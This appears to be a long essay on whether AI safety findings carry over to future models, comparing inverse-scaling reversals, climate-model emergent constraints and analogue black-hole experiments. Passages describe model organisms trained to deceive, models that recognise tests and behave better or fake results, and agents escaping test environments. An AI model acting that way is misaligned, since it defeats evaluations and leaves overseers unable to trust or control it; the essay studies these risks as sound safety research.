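A target model can also fall within the tested range on every feature and still be unlike any model in the ensemble. Suppose a researcher records the size of each of five models and the share of its post-training that consisted of long tasks with tools.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of post-training on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 50% |
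| B | 14 | 40% |
| C | 70 | 25% |
| D | 200 | 10% |
| E | 400 | 5% |
| Target | 300 | 45% |

The target model is within the ensemble's range for both size (8 to 400 billion parameters) and the share of its training spent on long tasks (5% to 50%). But the large models in the ensemble had little training on long tasks, and nobody has tested a model that is both large and heavily trained on them.

Now suppose that all five models hide their mistakes from users in 2% of tasks. These results fit a rule that every model does so 2% of the time. They also fit a rule that the rate is 2% except in models with over 100 billion parameters and a share above 20%, where it is 30%. The target's rate would be 2% under the first rule and 30% under the second. Testing fifty more models along the same diagonal would not show which rule is right, but testing one model with 200 billion parameters and a share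 of 40% could.

If each of the five features in the first table had only two levels, there would be 32 combinations, and an ensemble of 12 models would miss at least 20 of them. With ten features there would be 1,024 combinations. Applying a finding to a new model therefore almost always means extrapolating in some respect, and the researcher has to judge which respects matter. Knowing the mechanism behind the finding helps most, because it can show that some untested combinations would not change the finding.

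### What more agreement narrows

Testing more present models makes a prediction inside the range more certain. It can seem to do the same outside the range, for a reason that is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, use the standard formula for the error of a prediction from a straight-line trend:

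error² = s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²]

M is the number of models, and s is roughly how far a typical model falls from the line. The target's value on the feature is x, the tested models' values are x_i, and their average is x̄. The last term grows as x gets further from x̄.

Suppose a researcher tests nine AI models from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, each larger than the last by the same factor. The prediction error is 1.05s for a target in the middle of that range, with 10 billion parameters, and 1.87s for a target with 10 trillion. Testing ten models at each size instead of one, with s unchanged, reduces these errors to 1.01s and 1.12s, so the prediction improves far more for the distant target than for the nearby one.

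This improvement depends on the line continuing through another hundredfold increase in size, and none of the 90 models provides any evidence about that. If the trend bends at 500 billion parameters, the researcher will have a narrow interval around the wrong number. More agreement among the tested models reduces the uncertainty about where the line runs within their size range, but not the uncertainty about whether it continues beyond that range.

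### Trends that reversed

Larger language models usually do better at a task than smaller ones. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, invited people to find tasks on which larger models did worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the contest drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. One winning task asked the model to write a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models were more likely to give the famous ending.

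The contest was well designed by the standards of robustness analysis. It covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training computation differed by a factor of about 100,000. Contestants developed their tasks on public models and the organisers checked them on private ones, so nobody could fit a task to the quirks of one series. Performance on most of the winning tasks fell with scale in the majority of model series.

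Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose again, and on one it improved with size. Testing the private models had shown whether the trend held for other developers' models at familiar sizes, but not whether it would hold at a new size, where it failed on most of the tasks.

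Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they did not test. Each task may contain an easier, distracting task, such as completing the famous quotation. Small models can do neither task and score at about chance. Medium-sized models learn the distracting one and score worse, while large models can ignore it and follow the instruction. An ensemble of small and medium-sized models would show a steady decline.

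Even after the reversal, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest on several tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite reversal on a task about instructions hidden in text, where performance first improved with scale and then got worse. The trends also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, the trends on the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became flat or U-shaped.

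By 2025 developers were also improving models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which the contest had not varied. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning did little harm on the old prize tasks. They then built new tasks on which it hurt performance. In one, the model read irrelevant mathematical puzzles and then had to say how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with a lot. OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by the distractions, though it tended to treat a trivial question as hard if the wording resembled a famous paradox.

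DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% on the fruit question with five distractors when it set its own reasoning length, but not when the researchers set it. Longer reasoning may therefore have been a result of R1's confusion and not its cause. But Claude's accuracy fell even when the researchers set the length, which shows that a new way of scaling can bring failures that the old one did not.

Recent work finds more irregularity at the level of individual subtasks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 image-and-text models from four families. They compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask, such as solving jigsaws or spotting forged images. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one. This happened in three or more families on thirteen of the subtasks.

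Many of the individual cases could be noise, since only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The largest differences are harder to attribute to noise. Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model solved 84% of the jigsaws, while the 30-billion-parameter version solved 60%. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it is larger only in total parameters. But a model that uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token also scored 22 percentage points lower than the 4-billion-parameter model.

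The shape of the curves matters most for prediction. In 87% of the 171 combinations of family and subtask where Saxena and colleagues found a reversal, accuracy went up and down as model size increased instead of falling steadily. A researcher who saw two neighbouring sizes could easily have predicted the wrong direction for the third.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports reversals on text benchmarks too. On 115 of 1,485 problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1%, against 41.5% for models with at least 70 billion. The study selected these problems because the smaller models did better on them, which explains part of the gap. The other 92% showed no such reversal, so the prediction that a larger model will do better on a given problem will still usually be right.

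### Relationships that weakened in the next climate models

Climate scientists have a more systematic record of how findings fare when a new generation of models arrives. Since they can't observe the future climate, they look for something observable today that correlates with climate sensitivity across their models. For instance, models in which low tropical clouds respond strongly to warmer seas may also warm more when carbon dioxide doubles. Scientists then measure the real clouds' response and use the trend across models to estimate the likely sensitivity. They call this an emergent constraint. An AI researcher would do much the same by finding a quick test that predicts harmful behaviour across present models, then giving a new model only that test.

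Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints on CMIP6, the newest archive of climate models. Scientists had proposed all 11 before CMIP6 results were available, most of them using the previous archive, CMIP5. The table gives the share of the variation in climate sensitivity that five of the constraints explained.

| What scientists measure | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| How low tropical clouds' reflectivity changes with sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
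| Difference in cloud cover between the tropics and southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Error in rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | Under 1% |
| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | 31% | 1% |
| How the extent of low ocean cloud follows the seasons | 5% | 62% |

Eight of the 11 constraints were statistically significant in CMIP5. Only three of those eight were still significant in CMIP6, and each explained less than half as much of the variation as before. One constraint, which was weak in CMIP5, changed direction. The constraints' ranges for climate sensitivity widened by 51% on average. Caldwell and colleagues had already tested five older constraints on CMIP5 in 2018, and only one passed.

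The constraint in the last row of the table explained 38% of the variation among the CMIP5 models in its original paper, but only 5% once Schlund and colleagues added 11 more models. Yet it did better than any other constraint in CMIP6. Its performance depends so much on which models are included that neither its good results nor its bad one is strong evidence about whether the relationship holds.

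Chance explains some of the failures. Climate models produce thousands of variables, and Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) warn in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful* that scientists who keep searching them will find strong correlations by accident. A plausible physical explanation is weak protection against this, because the climate system is so connected that scientists can usually find one.

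Other constraints may have failed because the new models differed from one another in a new way. In CMIP5, models disagreed about climate sensitivity mainly because they disagreed about low clouds over subtropical oceans. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean were part of the reason the most sensitive models differed from the rest. A measurement of subtropical clouds could therefore still be accurate but no longer predict overall climate sensitivity.

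Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, traced one failure to a single assumption. The constraint used year-to-year variation in temperature, and it came from a simple physical theory in which

climate sensitivity ∝ (Q/σ) × Ψ

Here Ψ measures the variation, Q is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, and σ is the strength of the random push on the climate from weather. If Q and σ are about the same in every model, or at least unrelated to sensitivity, Ψ alone predicts sensitivity well. From CMIP5 to CMIP6, the correlation between σ and sensitivity went from −0.09 to −0.58, and the correlation between Ψ and sensitivity fell from 0.66 to 0.31. When Williamson and colleagues divided Ψ by σ, the result was strongly related to sensitivity in both archives.

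So the prediction failed even though the theory was sound. The scientists had stated the assumption, but nothing in the older models suggested that it would stop being true. The repair did not restore the constraint either, because nobody can measure σ well enough in the real climate. An AI researcher could easily end up in the same position, with a sound explanation of why a quick test works but no way to check that its conditions hold in a new model.

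The comparison with climate models is not exact, because a relationship that weakens in CMIP6 might still hold for the Earth. Newer climate models are not automatically right. A claim about the next generation of AI models is about those models themselves, so if the finding does not hold in them, the claim is false.

### The case for expecting findings to last

Some findings have continued to hold through large changes in deep learning. In 2013, a year after the image classifier AlexNet started the current era, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Since then, developers have moved to pretraining on enormous collections of data, and models have become able to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the main partial remedy across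 architectures is still to train the network on them.

In a second case, work from around 2016 showed that a pretrained network needs fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more and better pretraining data reduce the number further. Someone who took these results seriously could have foreseen models that learn from a handful of examples, even though such models would have looked at the time like a complete break from earlier ones.

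Optimists therefore distinguish trends from findings. A trend may change when models gain a new ability, while a more general finding holds both before and after the change. Researchers have to state the finding at the right level of generality and consider what could stop it from holding.

Molecular biology has a longer record of extrapolating from simple systems to complex ones. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers known as the phage group studied viruses that attack bacteria, although many biologists doubted that such simple things could reveal much about complex organisms. Work in this tradition led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences and became a foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod's research on how the single-celled bacterium *E. coli* switches genes on and off also carried over in its essentials to animals, even though a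 human body has about 30 trillion cells.

One objection is that bacteria and people share ancestors, while a future AI system may share much less with a present one. Optimists answer that common ancestry did not guarantee that findings in bacteria would hold in humans. Gene regulation differs in detail between the two, and biologists could see only afterwards which parts carried over. The mechanisms that carry over between AI systems may also be obvious only in hindsight.

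A better reply is that biologists had already studied people and animals for centuries, so they knew which features of bacteria to look for and could check each result against the organism they cared about. An alien scientist who had only *E. coli* and wanted to learn about the intelligent beings on Earth might conclude that these beings reproduce by splitting in two and find their way mainly by sensing chemicals. AI researchers who want to learn about systems more capable than any that exist now are closer to the alien's position.

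The successful cases also come from memory, and people remember findings that lasted. To learn how often findings carry over, we would need a list drawn up in advance that includes the failures. The 11 climate constraints form such a list, and their record is much worse than the successful cases suggest. But most of them were correlations across a few dozen models at most, whereas anyone can produce a new adversarial example by experiment. The constraints' worse record may be a reason to trust findings that researchers can reproduce by intervention more than those they have only observed across an ensemble.

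### Why critics expect them to fail

Critics of this view are often thinking of studies on model organisms, which are models trained to show a behavior that researchers want to study. To investigate deception, for instance, researchers may train a small model to deceive and then look for ways to detect or remove the behavior. Some alignment researchers expect results from these models to fail on systems that are only moderately stronger or different, and so to contribute almost nothing to the safety of advanced AI.

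Their case is strongest where the behaviour depends on an ability the tested models lack. A weak model cannot maintain a consistent false story across weeks of work, so a method that detects its deception may rely on its inconsistencies. A fault that researchers install may also be shallower and easier to remove than one that arises in ordinary training.

A middle position is that general results may carry over to future models even though specific ones will not. A study of small agents will probably not yield a detector that works on a far more capable system. But it might show how the rewards in training shape what a model pursues, and that relationship might hold more widely. Even people who find this plausible worry that the relationship could be as hard to establish as the laws of psychology.

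Other optimists hope that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a trusted model can help monitor its successor and no single extrapolation will be large. Small steps would reduce the risk if the features that matter also changed gradually. But a small gain in general ability can take a model past a threshold, as the U-shaped curves suggest, and a developer can change the architecture or training method from one model to the next.

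The hardest threshold to deal with is the ability to recognise a test. If a model detects the test and behaves better as a result, the test no longer measures how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose ten models behave well because they are harmless, and an eleventh behaves well because it has recognised the test. Their results are identical, so the researcher sees an unbroken trend, even though the eleventh result doesn't show that the model is harmless. Adding more models like the eleventh would make the agreement look stronger.

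Researchers can also record how well each model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and compare its behaviour when the signs of a test are obvious and when they are faint. A finding that weakens as the signs get fainter should not carry over to a model that recognises every test, however well disguised. None of this would work on a system capable enough to fake its results throughout. Many optimists concede this, but argue that developers must use what they learn earlier to avoid building such a system.

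### Systems that are not language models

Future systems might differ from today's in kind. One might gain most of its abilities by adding to a memory, without changing its weights. Another might combine a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning, or learn to pursue goals before it has learned much about the world. A large group of agents might be far more capable than any of its members.

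Much of the current research could still be useful, because researchers could repeat it on new systems. A test that needs only a system's answers or actions can run on almost any system. Researchers could also train a new system on tasks it can cheat at, as they now do with language models, and see whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere. Some methods for studying a model's internal activity might work too, if different systems represent the world in similar ways. Research on the reasoning that language models write out before answering would help little with a system that writes nothing.

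Researchers can reuse an experiment's method on a new system, but the old finding might not hold there. Reusing the method saves time, since a good experiment takes years to develop and may then take only days to run. But it doesn't help people who need to know how the system will behave before they build it. The method may also fail in a way that is hard to spot. A questionnaire for identifying language models that flatter users might give clear scores for another kind of system, yet those scores might not predict its behavior at all.

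### Forward tests

Researchers can find out how well their conclusions carry over by making predictions about models that do not exist yet and waiting. The procedure is simple:

1. Fix the claim on existing models, including its grade, its defeaters, the test and the scoring rule.
2. Define the next generation by a rule, such as the first main assistant that each of five developers releases after a certain date.
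3. Publish a forecast for each model, as a probability or a prediction interval. Add a naive forecast for comparison, for example that each model will behave like the same developer's last one.
4. Run the test on every model that meets the rule and report all the results.
5. Score the forecasts, add the new models to the ensemble, revise the claim and start again.

A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, the researcher gave a probability of 0.88 that the target would back down. If it does, the score is (0.88 − 1)², or about 0.01. If it does not, the score is about 0.77. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. One score means little, but an average over many findings would show whether the researcher's confidence was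 justified and whether the ensemble had improved on the naive forecast.

If five developers all adopt a new training method in the same year, a finding that depends on the old method will fail in all their new models at once. Models from five developers therefore don't provide five independent tests of whether a finding will hold over time, and researchers need to test several generations of models to learn that.

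Researchers can partly test whether a claim will hold for future models by using models that already exist. A team could fit its claim to models released before 2025 and predict the behavior of those released afterwards. More ambitiously, it could develop safety methods only on an old model, such as GPT-4o, and test whether they stop a current agent from breaking out of its test environment. But researchers already know roughly what the later models do, and it is hard to keep that knowledge from influencing which claim they choose or how they design a method.

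Nowack and Watson-Parris recommend a related check for climate science. They fit a relationship to the historical part of each model's simulation and test whether it predicts the same model's future under strong warming, rather than correlating one number per model across an archive. Repeating this for dozens of models shows how often the relationship still holds when conditions change. AI researchers could similarly fit a relationship to the smaller or earlier models in each family and test it on its later ones.

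AI developers read the research and may train against a failure once it is well known, a complication that climate science lacks. The next generation of models then passes the test, and the finding seems not to carry over, although the underlying tendency may still appear when the test is worded differently. Forecasters should say whether they are predicting how released models will behave or what would happen if nobody intervened.

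### What a success or a failure shows

A single clear exception can refute a claim about every model with a certain core, if the test worked. Researchers can often repair the claim, as Williamson and colleagues did by taking σ into account. But the repaired claim has now been fitted to both generations of models, so only a third generation can test it. For the climate constraints, that generation will come from the next archive, CMIP7. According to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*, the first CMIP7 simulations ran in spring 2026, with initial results due later in the year.

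A success shows that the finding survived the last step from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a safety method has worked on five successive generations, with the generous assumption that it has the same independent chance of failing on each. If that chance were 45%, the method would still work five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five successes cannot rule out a failure rate nearly that high at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more would take 59 successes in a row.

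The generous assumption may also be wrong, because the next step may be larger than any before it or the first to cross a threshold that matters. Developers are most likely to take a dangerous step when the record so far looks good.

By Schupbach's standard, a finding that held when developers changed the architecture, the training method and the scale has passed harder tests than one that held through five slightly larger versions of the same model. A forecaster can record how much each generation differed from the last on the features that matter, and rely on the finding only when the next generation differs by a similar amount.

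When a new model exists and is safe to test, researchers should run the test on it. They need to extrapolate when they must decide before the model exists, when it might do damage during training, or when it might recognize the test and behave differently. For most findings, a wrong forecast does little harm, and researchers can learn from it. But if the finding is that a developer can keep control of its models, the first failure may come too late for anyone to use what they learn from it.

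## Whether agreement can stand in for a universality argument

To justify applying a finding to an untested model, a researcher can use a universality argument or point to agreement among models that differ. Philosophers have compared these two justifications most closely in a debate about black holes. Physicists cannot experiment on black holes, so they experiment on stand-ins.

### Black holes in the laboratory

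Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off faint heat radiation, but nobody has measured it. According to *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault, 2016), a black hole as heavy as the Sun would be about a hundred million times colder than the microwave radiation that fills space, so its own radiation would be far too faint to detect against that background. In 1981 William Unruh proposed a substitute. Sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form as light near a black hole, and where the fluid flows faster than sound, no sound can escape upstream. Applied to such a fluid, Hawking's calculation predicts faint radiation in the form of sound. Physicists have since built such analogues from flowing water, light in optical fibres and ultracold gases, and in 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum version of the effect in an ultracold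 gas.

The analogues matter because Hawking's calculation uses a theory at scales where physicists expect it to break down. Gravity stretches the waves enormously as they leave the black hole, so tracing them back to their origin gives wavelengths shorter than 10⁻³⁵ metres. Fluid analogues have a similar problem, since the equations for a smooth fluid fail at distances shorter than the spacing between molecules. If the radiation still appears in a fluid, the breakdown didn't prevent it there.

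In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold gave the debate's universality argument, a theoretical reason to expect the same of black holes. They showed that, under certain conditions, many possible changes to physics at very short wavelengths would leave the radiation almost unchanged in both fluids and black holes.

### Why confirmation levels off

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, analyse the inference from fluid to black hole using four statements:

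- M: the theory from which Hawking derived the radiation describes real black holes adequately.
- A: the corresponding theory describes the laboratory system adequately.
- E: experimenters observe the radiation in the laboratory system.
- X: physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation.

Observing E supports A but does not by itself support M, even though the two theories have equations of the same form, because the match might be a coincidence. But if X is true, both A and M are more likely, so evidence for A is also evidence for X, and evidence for X is evidence for M. The universality argument makes X plausible enough to take seriously. It must not make X certain, because then the experiments could not make X more likely.

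With several kinds of analogue, the probability of M rises by

x(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀)(γ − 1) / (xγ + 1 − x)

Here x is the starting probability of X, m₁ is the probability of M if X is true, and m₀ is the probability of M if X is false. The results are γ times as likely if X is true as if it is false. As successes accumulate, γ grows without limit and the rise in the probability of M approaches (1 − x)(m₁ − m₀). Adding this to the starting probability of M gives m₁. Laboratory experiments can at most make X certain, and they cannot change how likely M is if X is true.

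Dardashti and colleagues illustrate this with a difference of 0.8 between m₁ and m₀, and let each new kind of analogue multiply γ by 1.9. If m₁ is 0.9 and m₀ is 0.1, the probability of M changes as follows:

| Kinds of analogue that show the effect | X starts at 0.1 | X starts at 0.5 | X starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| One | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
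| Four | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Eight | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Any number | at most 0.90 | at most 0.90 | at most 0.90 |

Someone who already thinks X is likely gets most of the benefit from the first three or four kinds of analogue. A sceptic learns more from further kinds, but reaches the same maximum confidence in X.

In the earlier example of assistants that back down, there is also a limit to how much tests of present models can raise the probability for the new model. The researcher was only 70% sure that the developer would still train on people's ratings, so even proof that ratings cause the behaviour would raise the probability to just 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. It was already 0.71 after six tests, so further tests could add at most 0.08. Reliable confirmation from the developer that it still uses ratings would add 0.17.

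### Does the link assume the answer?

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that analogues cannot confirm anything about real black holes. They distinguish the claim that anything our theory of black holes describes accurately will radiate from the claim that actual black holes radiate. Analogues can support only the first, because the second also requires the theory to be true of black holes, and physicists wanted to detect the radiation partly to confirm that theory.

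In the Bayesian version, the contested assumption is that X and M are linked. Crowther and colleagues question whether there should be any link, however weak. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist thinks there is a 75% chance that any system organised in the right way is conscious, and a dualist puts the chance at 1%. On the Bayesian analysis, observing thousands of people should make the dualist more confident that the population of China as a whole is conscious. The dualist can reasonably object that observing individual people is irrelevant to that question.

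Evans and Thébault, in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, reply that every inductive argument must start by giving its conclusion some chance of being true. They also deny that a target has to be accessible. Nobody can take a sample from the core of a star, yet physicists have combined laboratory results with measurements of starlight and neutrinos to establish how stars make elements. This example is of limited help, because the neutrinos come from the core itself, and physicists have so far had no comparable signal from black holes. Evans and Thébault accept that analogue experiments alone could not establish Hawking radiation.

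Both sides are partly right, as we can see by splitting X in two. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that short-wavelength physics is irrelevant everywhere, a 0.3 chance that it is irrelevant in laboratory systems but matters in black holes, and a 0.4 chance that it matters in both. Each laboratory success supports the first two possibilities equally. Enough successes would eliminate the third and raise the first from 0.3 to 0.5. That increase is confirmation, contrary to what Crowther and colleagues claim. But further laboratory successes could not raise it above 0.5, because they cannot distinguish between the two remaining possibilities. A dualist in effect gives almost all the weight to the second possibility, so these successes hardly change their mind.

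For AI, the second possibility is that a detail that makes no difference in present models will matter in the next one. Agreement among present models cannot be evidence against this, however diverse the models are.

### Resting the inference on similarity

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, reject both positions. They doubt that the universality argument adds much, because it applies to black holes only if its conditions hold there. Unruh and Schützhold themselves wrote that exceptions "do not appear to be unphysical". Nappo and Cangiotti say that without such an argument, a variety of analogues is little more than a list of cases, which is weak evidence about a new case known to be different. But they think Crowther and colleagues set too strict a standard, since Galileo inferred from shadows that the Moon has mountains before anyone had confirmed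 that light travels in straight lines there.

Their alternative is material analogy, an idea from the philosopher Mary Hesse. An inference from one system to another needs to meet three conditions:

1. Scientists can recognise the similarities without first accepting the theory in question.
2. The similarities are relevant to what causes or explains the predicted effect.
3. Scientists know of no difference that would undermine the comparison.

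Nappo and Cangiotti argue that the analogues qualify. A black hole and a suitable fluid flow both have a stable boundary that waves cannot cross outwards, the waves in both have a top speed, and unknown or different physics at very small scales could affect both. They say the resulting support is limited but not negligible.

Their own Bayesian model relies on the statement that small-scale details make no difference across a range of systems that includes both fluids and black holes. We could split that statement in two just as we split X, so material analogy does not remove the ceiling. But it does show that we could raise the ceiling with better evidence that the target resembles the tested systems in relevant ways.

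The two accounts also imply different advice for experimenters. Dardashti and colleagues prove that, in their model, we learn more about black holes from a success in a system whose physics we are less sure of. Nappo and Cangiotti would rather make the analogue more like a black hole, and they point out that experimenters need to understand a system well to know whether they have measured the effect. AI researchers face the same trade-off. A model with an unusual architecture is a harder test, but the null result for the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B was difficult to interpret because the fine-tuning may not have worked.

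Field (2021), in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity*, lists eight assumptions the theory makes about the fluid, including that it has no viscosity, does not swirl and carries only small waves. Real experiments rarely if ever satisfy them all, but Field argues that the experiments are still useful for finding out which conditions produce the effect. Similarly, AI researchers can deliberately test models that lack part of the proposed core to find out where a finding stops holding.

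### Theories can also fall short

A universality argument is not always better than agreement among models. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) compares the universality arguments about black holes with the renormalization group, which explains why fluids and magnets behave alike near their critical points. The same mathematics shows that this behavior depends neither on the microscopic details within one kind of system nor on the differences between kinds. It applies only under stated conditions, such as short-range forces, and physicists have checked its predictions by measurement.

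None of the three arguments for Hawking radiation that Gryb and colleagues examine does as well as the renormalization group argument. One uses the symmetries of the horizon and allows for many kinds of unknown small-scale physics, but it applies only to idealised black holes. Another, by Unruh and Schützhold, suits realistic black holes and many laboratory systems, but it covers only a narrow set of changes to small-scale physics. It also predicts only the number of particles emitted, not everything measurable. Field (2021), in *Putting theory in its place*, likewise finds such arguments broadly unconvincing by comparison.

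A theory of AI could have the same defects. Its proof that width is irrelevant might cover only networks trained by a simplified rule that developers don't use. A researcher would then have to show that the result also holds for the rule they do use, perhaps by testing many models. Agreement across models can therefore support a universality argument as well as replace one.

### What can replace each part

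A good universality argument gives a reason why certain details are irrelevant, a boundary beyond which they may matter, and exceptions to expect. Agreement shows only that the details that varied made no visible difference. The methods available to AI researchers can supply some of the rest:

| Part of a universality argument | Diverse ensemble | Known mechanism | Forward test |
|---|---|---|---|
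| Evidence that a detail is irrelevant | For details that varied | For details the mechanism does not use | For details that changed between generations |
| A reason why it is irrelevant | No | Partly | No |
| A boundary | Roughly, if some tested models are exceptions | Partly, from what the mechanism needs | Only after a prediction fails |
| Exceptions to expect | No | Some | No, but it can check those that researchers predict |

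Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour comes closest to replacing a universality argument. If researchers know that a behaviour depends on a refusal direction, they can expect models without a working refusal direction to be exceptions. But they have found the mechanism only in the models they could inspect. A new model might produce the same behaviour in another way, or have an extra component that suppresses it.

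Even together, these methods cannot show that researchers have thought of every detail that matters. The renormalization group can do this within its limits, because it sorts all possible short-range interactions, including ones nobody has measured, into those that affect critical behaviour and those that fade away. For most findings about AI, researchers have only a list of the features they thought to vary.

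AI researchers have two advantages over physicists who study black holes. First, they can usually test the target model once it exists and they have access to it, so they can find out how often their inferences succeed. Second, they know that many AI models share ancestors. Nappo and Cangiotti note that biologists rely on common ancestry when they generalise from model organisms, and that nothing similar connects a fluid to a black hole. Shared ancestry reduces the number of independent models, but it also makes five Qwen models good evidence about a sixth, as long as the finding comes from something the family inherits.

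We can use Hesse's conditions as a checklist for the target. Suppose we expect a new assistant to back down when users object. We need to know, from its documentation or from an evaluator with access, that the developer trained it on people's ratings. We also need controlled training runs in which ratings produced the behaviour. Finally, we need to look for differences that could cancel the effect, such as later training that rewards the assistant for keeping correct answers. This last check is weak when a developer publishes little, because failing to find a difference is then poor evidence that none exists.

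### Judging a study

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The table below is for moderately strong conclusions, such as that a finding probably holds in a new model, when people could notice and correct an error. If an error could do serious harm, people should also test the new model itself before relying on the conclusion.

By this standard, the insecure-code results would not support a conclusion about a new developer's model, because the prediction interval for a new family is too wide. The refusal-direction finding has better support, but only for models that already have a working refusal direction.

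| Target | Evidence that would be enough | Claim that would still lack support |
|---|---|---|
| An untested present model from a known family | Several members of the family agree despite different sizes and post-training. The prediction interval for another member excludes zero effect. Nothing suggests that the new member lacks the core. | The finding holds in other families, or would survive a new post-training recipe. |
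| A present model from a new developer | Many families agree, and researchers can predict each family's result from the others. Some tested models lack the main rival causes, such as shared data. The new developer's recipe includes the core. | The effect will have a particular size, or has the same internal cause in every family. |
| A larger model | The finding holds at several sizes in more than one family. Researchers have confirmed the mechanism in the largest models they can inspect. Earlier forecasts succeeded across size increases at least as big as this one. | The finding will hold even if the model gains an ability that no tested model has, such as recognising every test. |
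| A model with a new architecture | Interventions show that the mechanism does not need the part that developers replaced. The finding appears in a small model with the new design and in a matched model with the old one. | Architecture never matters to the finding, or a large model with the new design will behave like the small one. |
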